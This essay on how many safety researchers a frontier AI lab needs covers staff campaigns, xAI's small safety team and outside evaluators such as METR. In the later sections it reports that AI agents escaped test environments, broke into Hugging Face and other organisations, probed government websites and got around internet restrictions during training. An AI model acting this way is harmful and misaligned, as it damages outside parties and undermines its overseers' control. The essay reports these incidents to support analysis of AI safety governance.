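They can therefore use only safeguards that need few resources and don't interfere with anyone else's work. If a safeguard makes another team's work harder, Shlegeris expects the company to remove it. The ten could still build something complicated, as long as nobody else had to deal with the complications. He assumes that, as in many startups, people who take the initiative get a fair amount of freedom to act.

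Shlegeris thought the ten could substantially reduce the risk from their company if they were really thoughtful about it. He wrote that "ten is much better than zero" and wanted every major developer to have at least some people like them.

He expected the ten to rely partly on outside research, because many more people who share their worries will work outside the company than inside it. He suggested that if the careless company is ahead of its rivals, more responsible labs should perhaps prioritize safety research that the ten can import over reducing the risks from their own models. If several labs are equally advanced, the ten should concentrate on stopping their own company from causing a catastrophe and leave research for general use to people at other labs. In both cases, a large group does research wherever conditions are good, and a few people apply the results at a company that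 would otherwise ignore them.

Shlegeris's career advice fits this division of labour. He usually advises people at companies with very few safety staff to stay, though he says it depends on their skills. He made an exception for Anthropic, where he thought many people would already try to install reasonable safeguards, so one more person would add much less. Anthropic might still be a good place to do research that other labs can use.

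### Would the company let them do anything?

A commenter called Zac replied that Shlegeris "far overestimates" the influence and resources that worried staff would have at such a company. Part of the disagreement was about compute. Shlegeris sometimes imagined that ten worried staff, 1 per cent of 1,000 researchers, would get 3 per cent of the compute. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind guessed 0.3 per cent, because safety teams usually need less compute than teams that make models more capable, and the company would expect less benefit from their work. Shah's guess looks more realistic, since OpenAI's Superalignment team ran short of compute even with a public promise and a co-founder behind it. But Shah also thought the ten could do useful work with 0.3 per cent.

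Shah's main objection was that almost anything useful affects other people's work. Even asking a busy engineer how a system works takes some of her time. Someone replied that he was relying too much on his experience of Google, whose systems are unusually complicated, and Shah agreed that this was possible. He could imagine the ten checking afterwards what the company's models had done in internal use, especially if the checks also produced information the company wanted.

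Both sides thought a lot would depend on who the ten were. Shah thought a well-chosen ten might achieve something, but ten safety researchers picked at random probably wouldn't. A defender of Shlegeris's view accepted that at least some of the ten would need drive and political skill that are rare among safety researchers. So a team's size is a poor guide to what it can do at a careless company.

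Another commenter listed ways the company could make it very hard to carry out even safety measures that take few resources. It might keep its teams from sharing information, hand its riskiest project to a small trusted group, or decide that people worried about safety cause trouble and stop hiring them. Having 100 safety-minded employees instead of ten would help little if the company kept them all off its riskiest project.

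### A few advisers and many researchers

Neel Nanda, the DeepMind team leader who inspired Xu's post, is more hopeful, and his company has an established safety team. He told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that people make bad predictions when they treat a large company as a single decision-maker. Once a company has more than about 1,000 employees, its leaders have to delegate. Different people look after different interests, and only important or disputed decisions reach the top, where busy leaders often rely on advisers.

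Nanda now thinks he was badly wrong to assume that a company would already be doing anything profitable and would block anything else, leaving a safety team little to change. Companies generally have nobody whose whole job is to look for neglected improvements, so useful safety work can go undone for a long time even when no one objects to it. A small team can do that work without first having to persuade anyone.

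Harder decisions need someone the executives trust. Nanda said a few senior people at DeepMind, including his manager, Shah, deal with the rest of the company on safety. He thinks they earn trust by being good technical advisers who don't exaggerate. If an alarming claim is overblown, he wants DeepMind's safety team to say so, because executives will then be more likely to listen when something is dangerous.

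Most people on the team support these advisers instead of trying to become one. Suppose an adviser recommends a monitor that blocks requests for help with cybercrime. Executives will want to know whether it works, how often it blocks innocent customers, what it costs to run and how much trouble it will cause the engineers who maintain the product. An adviser could hardly find all this out alone, but several researchers can test the monitor, make it cheaper to run and write the code. Managers agree more readily to finished code than to a request for their engineers' time.

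If Nanda is right, one trusted adviser supported by 20 researchers may achieve more than 21 people who all want to advise. A new recruit would then do the most good on a team whose adviser has the executives' attention but too little evidence to show them. However, Nanda has an interest in making DeepMind's safety team sound effective, and when he praised Shah's influence, he didn't name a decision that Shah had changed.

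Nanda also looks for allies who want the same tool for different reasons. Product teams dislike models that cheat on tasks, so they may welcome a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought. Once the company uses such a monitor, safety staff can more easily add checks for deception. A small safety team doesn't need to convince these allies that AI might cause a catastrophe.

### Can technical staff steer management?

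Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, doubts that most technical staff can steer a company. Many people have joined labs hoping to change their colleagues' beliefs, and in early 2025 she told 80,000 Hours that the record of this approach "looks pretty bad". She said that many of them had given up and left, and that only a small minority had done relatively well.

Barnes thinks influencing a lab is a specialised job, at which someone who is very good at organisational politics and plans to spend most of their time on it might succeed. But she often hears introverted technical people who write code eight hours a day say they hope to do it too. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed them both, put her view to Nanda, who saw some truth in it. Nanda replied that a programmer can help someone else do the persuading, which is possible only if the lab already has such a person.

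Barnes still wants "at least a few people who really care at each lab". They could install basic safeguards and test models for danger even if the company refused to cooperate with outsiders. They could also blow the whistle if the company lied to regulators. She thinks most other alignment research would go better outside the labs, partly because outside work is easier to share. She also suspects an extra person adds less to a company team that already has "a tonne of people".

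METR competes with the labs for staff, so Barnes has an interest in discouraging people from joining them. Nanda recruits for a lab, but he also wants every company building frontier models to have an excellent safety team, whatever its leaders believe. Although they disagree about how much insiders can influence a company, neither wants any frontier lab to lack capable safety staff.

### Getting safeguards into a product

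Shah thinks DeepMind's safety team has plenty of ideas, and that the hard part is implementing them. In a December 2025 conversation with Wiblin, he said that a model such as Gemini has to meet perhaps 100 requirements at once, such as following instructions, running quickly and speaking several languages. A change meant to make the model safer can cause unexpected problems with any of these. Filters outside the model are easier to change, but they can't solve every problem.

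Because of this, he said, a company can make only a few safety changes at a time. He believes that DeepMind's leaders care about safety, but that outsiders can better predict a company's behaviour by thinking of it as apathetic. He thinks outsiders should explain exactly what the company needs to do and why this won't harm anything else it cares about. His own team increasingly needs people who will get an obvious improvement into the product, and has less need for people who want to find the ideal method and write a paper about it.

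Shah's account could support either one large team or several small ones. If DeepMind is short of engineers, each good recruit may get another safeguard into the product. But if the company can adopt only three safety changes a year, and ten engineers can deliver all three, another ten would add almost nothing. At a lab with no such engineers, they might deliver three more. Shah wanted more people with these skills, which suggests DeepMind had not reached such a limit, but he also said it was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI.

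Good ideas can come from people outside the company. Shah found Redwood's work on how to monitor models that their developers don't trust more useful than any other outside research. DeepMind had always planned to monitor its models, but Redwood gave it a better way to judge how well the monitoring worked. Shlegeris hopes outsiders can help the ten employees he imagines at a careless company in the same way, although DeepMind has far more safety researchers than that company would.

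### The safest lab or the most reckless?

Wiblin asked Nanda whether a safety-minded researcher would do more good at a company already quite focused on safety or at one where she might be among the few who cared about it. Nanda said the answer was "somewhere in the middle". He thought certain people could have a big impact at a lab less interested in safety, but that many would largely fail.

Nanda described the sort of person who might succeed there. She has experience of getting things done in organisations, and she notices opportunities without waiting for someone to give her one. She can work cheerfully with people who disagree with her about important things, since someone who finds this a daily strain will probably burn out. She also thinks independently. Nanda finds it takes effort to hold views very different from those of the people around him, and he said that people who are no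 better at this than him probably shouldn't go.

His answer supports spreading out only for people with an unusual combination of skills. A new graduate who needs a mentor would probably struggle on a team of three, even if the company badly needed more safety staff. The people best suited to such a team are also the ones other labs most want as advisers, so sending them to a careless company deprives those labs of their advice.

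### Small teams at xAI and Meta

xAI, with its team of two or three for preventing serious harms, is probably the nearest real example of Shlegeris's careless company, though other employees worked on different kinds of safety. In July 2025 it launched a new model without publishing the results of any safety tests, according to Nolan's *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* quotes Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, who called this "reckless". Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that it was "false" to say the company had done no tests for dangerous capabilities. Both may be right, since a company can test a model without publishing the results.

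xAI's safety staff did get some things done. When Norman Mu left, he listed the milestones of the safety team he had led, which included the company's first risk management framework, its first model cards (documents that describe a model and its tests) and several rounds of safety training. But the framework set a low standard. According to the LessWrong critique *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, its main test for misalignment required only that a model be dishonest less than half the time on a particular benchmark.

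The company then lost several of its safety leaders. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety, resigned in February 2026, and at least six other researchers left within a few weeks, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). Mu, Vincent Stark and Alex Chen, who all led work related to safety, had also left by then. Intelligibberish's *When AI Safety Teams Quit*, an unsigned web article, says none of the three gave a reason. Observer's *Elon Musk Loses Half of xAI’s Founding Team* (2026) reported that Hendrycks stayed on as an adviser.

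After the departures, Musk reorganised xAI into four groups, working on its chatbot, coding, video and AI agents. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," he told employees, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). People may still work on safety within those groups, but it is not the main purpose of any of them. An anonymous former employee told The Verge that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship, The Decoder reported. Another, also anonymous, called safety a "dead org" at the company, according to Futurism's *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company's Carelessness*.

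Engineer Devin Kim claims in a lawsuit that xAI fired him in September 2025 for repeatedly complaining to his supervisors about safety, shortly before he was due to speak to the company's leaders on the subject. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported the allegation. Kim now runs an AI safety think tank, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

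xAI's record supports part of Shlegeris's argument. A few people got the company to adopt procedures that it had lacked, but they don't seem to have persuaded its chief executive to accept limits that he disliked. Shlegeris had warned that his ten would need to tread lightly, and if Kim's account is true, it shows what can happen to someone who doesn't. The public record wouldn't show quiet work such as monitoring a model inside the company, so xAI is stronger evidence against open persuasion than against everything a small team might do.

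Meta is a less useful test because it did not tell the Future of Life Institute how large its safety teams are. This makes it hard to say whether the teams are small, let alone whether recent departures have weakened them.

### Is there a critical mass?

If ten people can't change a chief executive's mind, perhaps 100 or 1,000 could. The threshold model and Ray's case for Anthropic both depend on something like this. Two well-known studies suggest that a minority becomes much more influential once it makes up a large enough share of a group.

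The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter studied about 20 women in a sales force of some 300 people at a large American company. In *Some Effects of Proportions on Group Life* (1977), she argued that when a minority makes up less than roughly 15 per cent of a group, the majority treats its members as "tokens", who represent their kind and not just themselves. Colleagues watched the women closely, exaggerated their differences from the men and expected them to fit stereotypes. Kanter thought even two tokens would struggle to form a powerful alliance. She argued that at around 35 per cent, members of a minority could support each other and begin to affect the group's culture.

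A lone safety researcher could face similar problems. If she raises a false alarm, her colleagues may conclude that safety researchers always exaggerate, whereas if she were one of 50, they might blame only her. But Kanter's percentages were rough categories, and she did not measure a tipping point. A researcher can also keep her fears to herself until she has earned some trust, while the women Kanter studied couldn't hide their sex.

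Damon Centola and colleagues looked directly for a tipping point in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018). They divided 194 people into ten online groups. In each round, players in pairs saw the same picture of a face and each suggested a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added people who always used a different one. The new name took over when these people made up about 25 per cent of the group, but not when they made up less.

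This is weak evidence about a company with a chief executive. All the players had equal power, and none could overrule the group or remove a stubborn player. At a lab, the chief executive could release a model even if a quarter of the staff agreed it was too dangerous. The players also had no reason to care which name won, as long as they matched their partners. Employees and investors may lose a lot of money if a company delays a product, so they have a reason to resist the delay.

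The experiment may apply better to habits that colleagues enforce on each other. If researchers start to expect a safety test before every internal experiment, a newcomer will probably run one without an order from the chief executive. Centola and colleagues expected the tipping point to vary between settings, so even here there is no good reason to aim for exactly 25 per cent.

If it did take a quarter of a lab's staff, safety teams would fall far short. Glass.ai estimated that they make up about 3.4 per cent of staff across four labs. Safety-minded people in other departments would narrow the gap, but people who share a belief don't always act on it. Barnes recalled that many of her colleagues at OpenAI, if asked the right series of questions, would put the chance that their work would kill everyone at 10 or 20 per cent, but "it just wasn't really connecting".

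It also matters which group the minority belongs to. Ten people are 1 per cent of a company with 1,000 employees, but two people are a quarter of an eight-person executive committee. A few trusted advisers may be enough if a lab's leaders already share the researchers' worries. Otherwise, even a quarter of the staff may fail, unless the leaders need them too much to ignore them.

### What needs numbers

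A few capable people can test a model for dangerous abilities, install a filter or advise an executive who already listens. One person with access to the evidence can blow the whistle, and having more such people makes it more likely that at least one will. If each has a 5 per cent chance of speaking out, and they decide independently, the chance that someone does is 14 per cent with three people and over 99 per cent with 120. But colleagues rarely decide independently. Wiblin noted that hundreds of people at OpenAI put up with its secret exit agreements before Kokotajlo refused to.

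Small teams are also fragile. Suppose each member independently has a 30 per cent chance of leaving in a given year. A team of three then has about a 22 per cent chance of losing at least two-thirds of its members that year, while a team of ten has about a 1 per cent chance. The larger team's advantage shrinks if people leave for the same reason, as many did at OpenAI in 2024, but it is still more likely to keep someone who knows how the safeguards work.

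A lab with many projects needs more safety staff to keep up with them. Three people, however good, can't closely follow 20 teams that are all training or changing models. A safety team that small has to decide which risks to ignore, and it may not know enough about a project to choose well.

Threatening to leave usually takes the most people to work. If ten worried employees quit a company of 1,000, it loses 1 per cent of its staff, and an executive who found them annoying may be glad to see them go. If 300 threaten to quit, he may have to delay a product or give way. But he has to believe they would do it, and each of them risks her salary and shares. Many would leave only if they were confident enough others would too, so they need to know and trust one another before the dispute starts.

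Who would leave also matters. A company can release a model without most of its safety staff, but not without the people who train it and run its computing clusters. Its leaders may fear losing five engineers they can't replace more than losing 50 safety researchers. In the made-up comparison of two labs, Lab B has a smaller safety staff than Lab A, but its leaders would have much more to fear from a walkout because it has far more safety-minded people in other jobs.

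## When have employees changed what a lab's leaders decided?

Employees who disagree with their leaders can argue from inside or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses "voice" and "exit" in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, and noticed that exit can weaken voice. The people who care most about an organisation's quality often leave first if they have somewhere better to go, and the organisation then declines with fewer complaints. He had seen this in Nigeria, where the railways lost their most demanding customers to lorries and were under little pressure to improve.

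Hirschman thought voice worked best when leaders believed that their critics might leave but would prefer to stay. Leaders can ignore a critic who has nowhere else to go, and a critic who has already left has little left to threaten them with. He used "loyalty" for whatever keeps people in place long enough to argue. Amodei advises people who disagree with their leaders to leave, whereas Leike, when he left OpenAI, asked those who stayed to use their voice.

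Staff at AI labs have tried to change their leaders' decisions, and several of these disputes became public. The cases differ in who applied the pressure, what they wanted and how much the leaders conceded. In most of them, something other than staff pressure could explain the result.

### The staff who brought Altman back

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within a few days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter telling the directors to reinstate him and resign. They said they might otherwise follow him to Microsoft, which had promised jobs to all of them. Sutskever signed too, although he had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned as chief executive in less than a week, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

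No later staff campaign at a frontier lab has won so much so quickly. The signers' threat to leave was easy to believe because they had a new employer waiting and would have kept the same boss. They also had money at stake, because the dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

Microsoft and other investors also pressed the board to bring Altman back, and the directors never explained the firing well enough to win much support. Nobody can say whether the employees would have succeeded without the investors, but the board could have done little with the company if nine-tenths of its staff had left.

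The signers were defending their chief executive, not asking for a safety measure. Two of the directors who lost their seats, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were known for their concern about the risks of AI. They had formal power over the company and still lost to a bloc of its employees. Employees who wanted to delay a dangerous model would find it harder to make the same threat, because a delay would probably reduce the value of their shares, whereas Altman's return protected it.

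### OpenAI's exit agreements

The fight over OpenAI's exit agreements began with far fewer people. When Kokotajlo left in April 2024, he refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company. He believed this would cost him his shares, which he said made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. The following month, the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreements in Vox. They barred signers from even mentioning that the agreements existed.

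Altman apologised. Within about a week, OpenAI told former employees that it would not take their vested shares, and it released most of them from the promise. Kokotajlo and a few others had wanted to speak freely without losing their shares, and they won that freedom for hundreds of people.

Press coverage probably mattered more than pressure from inside. Piper had obtained company documents, which made the terms hard to deny, and her first report appeared in the same week that Sutskever and Leike left. OpenAI also said it had never enforced the clause, so by dropping it the company gave up little except control over what former staff said. It would have given up much more by conceding a dispute over compute or a release date.

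### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former lab employees published an open letter asking for stronger protection for people who raise concerns about AI. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The Hill also mentioned Anthropic, probably because Nanda, one of the two from DeepMind, had once worked there. Six of the 13 withheld their names.

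The signers argued that, without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. They wanted companies to stop banning criticism related to risk and to support open discussion of it. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent expert body, as well as protection for people who went public after these routes failed.

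Platformer complained that the signers gave few details of what had alarmed them. The lack of detail made the letter less persuasive, though the signers could fairly reply that they were objecting partly to confidentiality agreements.

None of the three companies is known to have adopted the whole list. In September 2025, California passed SB 53, which protects some lab employees who report catastrophic risks. The letter may have strengthened the case for such protection, but it was one of many influences on a law passed more than a year later.

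Former employees also appealed to officials who already had power over OpenAI. In April 2025, more than 30 people, nine of them former OpenAI employees, wrote to California's attorney general to oppose the company's plan to remove its business from nonprofit control, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control, crediting discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Musk was also suing to stop the plan. The former employees got much of what they wanted, but they had help from people who had the legal power to block the change.

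### Google and OpenAI staff on military AI

In February 2026, Anthropic was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI, whose employees wanted their own leaders to refuse the same uses. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported on 27 February that more than 200 of them had signed an open letter. The Decoder's early count was 175 signers from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI, and by 10 March the total was close to 900, according to Fortune (2026).

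In the letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", employees asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together", as Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported. The signers thought the government was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in. In a passage quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, they wrote that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". By signing publicly, staff could show each company that the other was also under pressure to refuse.

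OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon anyway. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic then argued over whether the deal kept to the limits the signers wanted. Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater", and Altman responded with an indirect attack on Anthropic, Fortune reported. The letter didn't keep the companies united, though it may have made OpenAI's leaders more careful about the terms.

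More than 100 AI employees at Google sent a separate letter to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same limits. The Decoder noted that Dean had already expressed support for Anthropic's position. If Google had adopted those limits, it would have been hard to tell whether its staff had persuaded Dean or merely agreed with him.

After failing to get their own leaders to stand with Anthropic's in a dispute with the government, some Google and OpenAI employees filed a court brief, in a personal capacity, supporting the rival lab.

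### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, staff from several labs published the largest such statement so far. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signers say that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then happen faster than people can understand or control the results. They also say that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

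There were 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The total had passed 1,200 by the next day (Fortune, 2026), and the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 in early August. The best breakdown by company comes from *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the public list saved on launch day.

| Employer | Signatures | Share of the total |
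|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

The signers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would make up a little under a tenth of the workforce Glass.ai estimates. This is a rough figure because some of the Google signers work outside DeepMind, but it is well below the quarter that swayed the groups in Centola's experiment. The share at Anthropic must be higher than the average.

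Many signers gave only the vague title "member of technical staff", but the list includes OpenAI's lead for pre-training systems, Anthropic's head of Claude Code, a recruiter and a content producer. Well-known safety researchers such as Leike, Shah and Nanda also signed, as did people who run the companies' research, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

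The statement had so many senior signers that it is hard to call it a case of staff pressing their leaders. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond (Gold, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026).

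Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signers at launch, about a quarter, withheld their names. Nearly half the signers of the "Right to Warn" letter did so, but this statement criticised no employer and had several executives at the top of its list, so that is still a lot of people to be worried about signing openly.

The letter's modest request helped it attract so many signers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, pointed out that it asks for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. It also avoids spelling out the worst dangers, so people with quite different fears could sign. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis, The Decoder reported. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Neither signature should be counted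 as a vote for stopping any particular training run.

### What followed the statement

Six weeks later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. He linked to the staff statement and adopted its phrase. He also promised to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to what Anthropic's employees have. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to admit such evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

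In late September, six companies signed a White House accord that included outside evaluation, and the US and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline is a small part of what the signers had asked for. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation, including limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

Amodei gave the staff statement little credit in his own explanation. He wrote in September that two things had convinced him: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He had also signed the statement himself in July, so by September it can't have needed to persuade him.

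Schulman, who signed as chief scientist of Murati's company, Thinking Machines, suggested a more plausible effect. He said the statement helped establish "common knowledge", meaning that people at each lab knew how many others were worried and knew that everyone else could see it too. An executive who already wanted to slow down could then more easily argue that rivals might do the same. This may have made the September pledges easier to make. Nothing that followed shows that the signers got their leaders to do anything those leaders opposed.

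### Why OpenAI and Anthropic paused training

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training in the weeks after the statement, but the dates and the companies' explanations suggest they did so because of incidents rather than the statement. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Axios reported on 30 July, two days after the statement appeared, that Altman had said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training. The statement had circulated privately beforehand, so its organisers might have had some influence, but the breach is enough to explain the pause.

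OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, Axios later reported. In July, Altman may have been describing the same pause or an earlier one. OpenAI paused training again in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training had got around restrictions on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Both agencies attributed the pause to the models' behaviour.

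Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Amodei later wrote that every lab should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. There is no public evidence that a staff campaign caused Anthropic's pause either.

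However, before an incident leads a lab to stop a training run, someone has to find it in the records, recognise how serious it is and persuade an executive to accept the cost of stopping. Altman said in September that pacing had been "a primary topic" of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Employees could have affected the length or scope of the pauses without leaving any public trace. If so, they did it through their ordinary jobs, and a lab with nobody able to do those jobs might have carried on training.

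### The objections nobody hears about

When an employee persuades her manager to delay a release, neither of them has much reason to announce it. People usually go to the press after their leaders have refused them. Public disputes are therefore a biased sample, mostly of cases in which private objections had failed.

The bias can hide large differences between labs. Suppose staff at one lab raise 100 serious objections in a year and its leaders accept 60. Employees take ten of the other 40 to the press and win two. At a second lab, leaders accept only five of 100 objections, and employees also take ten to the press and win two. An outsider sees employees win two of ten public disputes at each lab, although staff got their way 62 times at the first and only seven times at the second.

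It is just as hard to tell why a company changes its position. In October 2026, thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* repeated a critic's complaints about Anthropic, including that it had written to Congress blaming faulty test settings for incidents in which Claude attacked outsiders, and had later retreated from that position. Anthropic's own researchers or lawyers may have objected to the letter, or the company may have responded to public criticism.

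Anthropic's staff have rarely criticised the company in public, but their silence is also hard to interpret. Its leaders might listen to them, or the staff might be loyal, afraid of losing money, or already in agreement with most of what the company does. Coxon's name was on "Pacing the Frontier" about six weeks before he resigned, so anyone who knew only that he had signed it would have counted him among the staff whose leaders agreed with them.

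Labs could make this easier to judge by publishing how many recommendations their safety staff made, how many the executives accepted and how long the decisions took. Without these figures, the public cases are better evidence of which kinds of pressure can work than of how often staff get their way.

### One bloc or groups at several labs?

The employees who restored Altman achieved more than the signers of any cross-company letter. They made up about nine-tenths of one company, they could all leave together, and they wanted something its board could grant quickly. This supports the view that having many people at one lab can be decisive. But safety-minded employees are unlikely to make up such a large share of any large lab, or to be so united on a question that could cost them money.

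The dispute over exit agreements needed far fewer people because the demand was specific and OpenAI's conduct was embarrassing. A few employees with documents can win a dispute like this at any company, as long as one of them is willing to accept the consequences. This is a reason to have at least some such people at each lab.

When leaders say that competition prevents them from acting, staff spread across several labs can show each company that people at the others would welcome the same restraint. Of the 1,134 people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" at launch, 601 worked outside Anthropic. If all the signers had worked at Anthropic, officials could have dismissed the statement as one company's attempt to slow its rivals, and OpenAI's leaders would not have heard the request from their own chief scientist.

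The military letter is the best evidence against relying on letters signed across companies. Its signers worked at two rival companies and clearly understood the problem of divided labs, but OpenAI still made its deal. "Pacing the Frontier" won the companies' endorsement for a request to the government, which required no immediate sacrifice from them. No cross-company letter has yet gotten a lab to give up something valuable that its leaders wanted to keep.

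Amodei describes a way for people who gather at one lab to influence the others. When candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He wrote in November that, "almost without fail", those companies became much more interested in the practice after a few candidates did this. In Hirschman's terms, the candidates add voice to exit. Without the explanation, a company would have to guess why people went elsewhere.

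He named neither the practices nor the companies, so outsiders can't check whether the companies changed anything or were only interested. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi liked the idea but worried that candidates might praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much it mattered. The method also works only if other labs still hope to hire these candidates. If those labs came to expect every safety-minded researcher to choose Anthropic regardless, they would have less reason to copy its practices.

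### Can outside evaluators replace insiders?

The evaluators that Amodei promised in September could do some of the work that now falls to worried employees. He wants them to check whether a company follows its own safety practices, to report incidents and to examine training as well as finished models. If they could do this at every lab, safety-minded researchers would have less need to spread out to keep watch on each company.

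Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving such access to a team from METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the team has six people, with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. METR can publish without Anthropic's permission, although Anthropic can remove information in narrow categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

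METR's team is better placed than an employee to publish alarming findings about a lab. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. A researcher who publishes such a finding about her own employer may risk her job and a large part of her savings, whereas METR's staff are employed to publish them.

The arrangement also provides part of what the "Right to Warn" signers asked for. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risk, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. An employee worried about a training run can therefore speak to an independent expert without resigning or calling a journalist. Reuters reported that METR had also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff.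 How well this works will depend on whether employees trust METR to protect them.

But METR's first results show that the public may still not see much of the evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), one of Anthropic's four conditions for good evaluation was the freedom to publish observations without prior restrictions. Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable aim for a company worried about a race, and it also protects its commercial lead. Readers know that evidence is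 missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He thought they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and that more of them would be needed as the models improved. Because six people can't see everything, they will often need an employee to tell them where to look, and that employee has to understand the danger well enough to recognise it.

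Other labs are less certain to be covered. OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement, and it signed the White House accord along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. But Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that companies choose their own evaluators. A careless lab could choose a lenient evaluator or give it very little access.

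Evaluators at a lab like xAI might have reported in 2025 that two or three people were not enough to prevent serious misuse. But the evaluators would not have written the filters, trained the model to refuse dangerous requests or fixed the problems they found. A researcher who would have joined such a lab mainly to monitor it could do that work at METR instead, while one who builds safeguards would still need to work at the lab.

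## What are the costs of gathering safety staff at one lab?

Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, much of it studying how advanced AI might lead to catastrophe. He left for Anthropic in November 2025, although he thought it might already be taking too much of the field's talent, which he called "a real concern" in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. People who work at the same company may come to think alike and hesitate to criticise it. Its status may distort where others want to work, and some of its staff might do more good elsewhere. The field also becomes more exposed to that company's failures. Carlsmith said he was mostly "biting the bullet" on making this concentration worse by joining.

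### Why Carlsmith joined anyway

Carlsmith wanted to help write Claude's constitution. He thought his background suited him unusually well to this work, and that he could do it notably better at Anthropic than elsewhere. After years of writing about AI companies from a distance, he also hoped to see up close how they work. He saw some benefit in having more colleagues with a similar focus.

He took seriously an argument that this job would do little about the worst danger, because a rule against taking over the world may be easy to write but hard to make a model obey. He replied that a model could also do great harm by following its instructions, as King Midas suffered from getting exactly the golden touch he had asked for. The constitution might also affect other risks, such as misuse by people seeking power.

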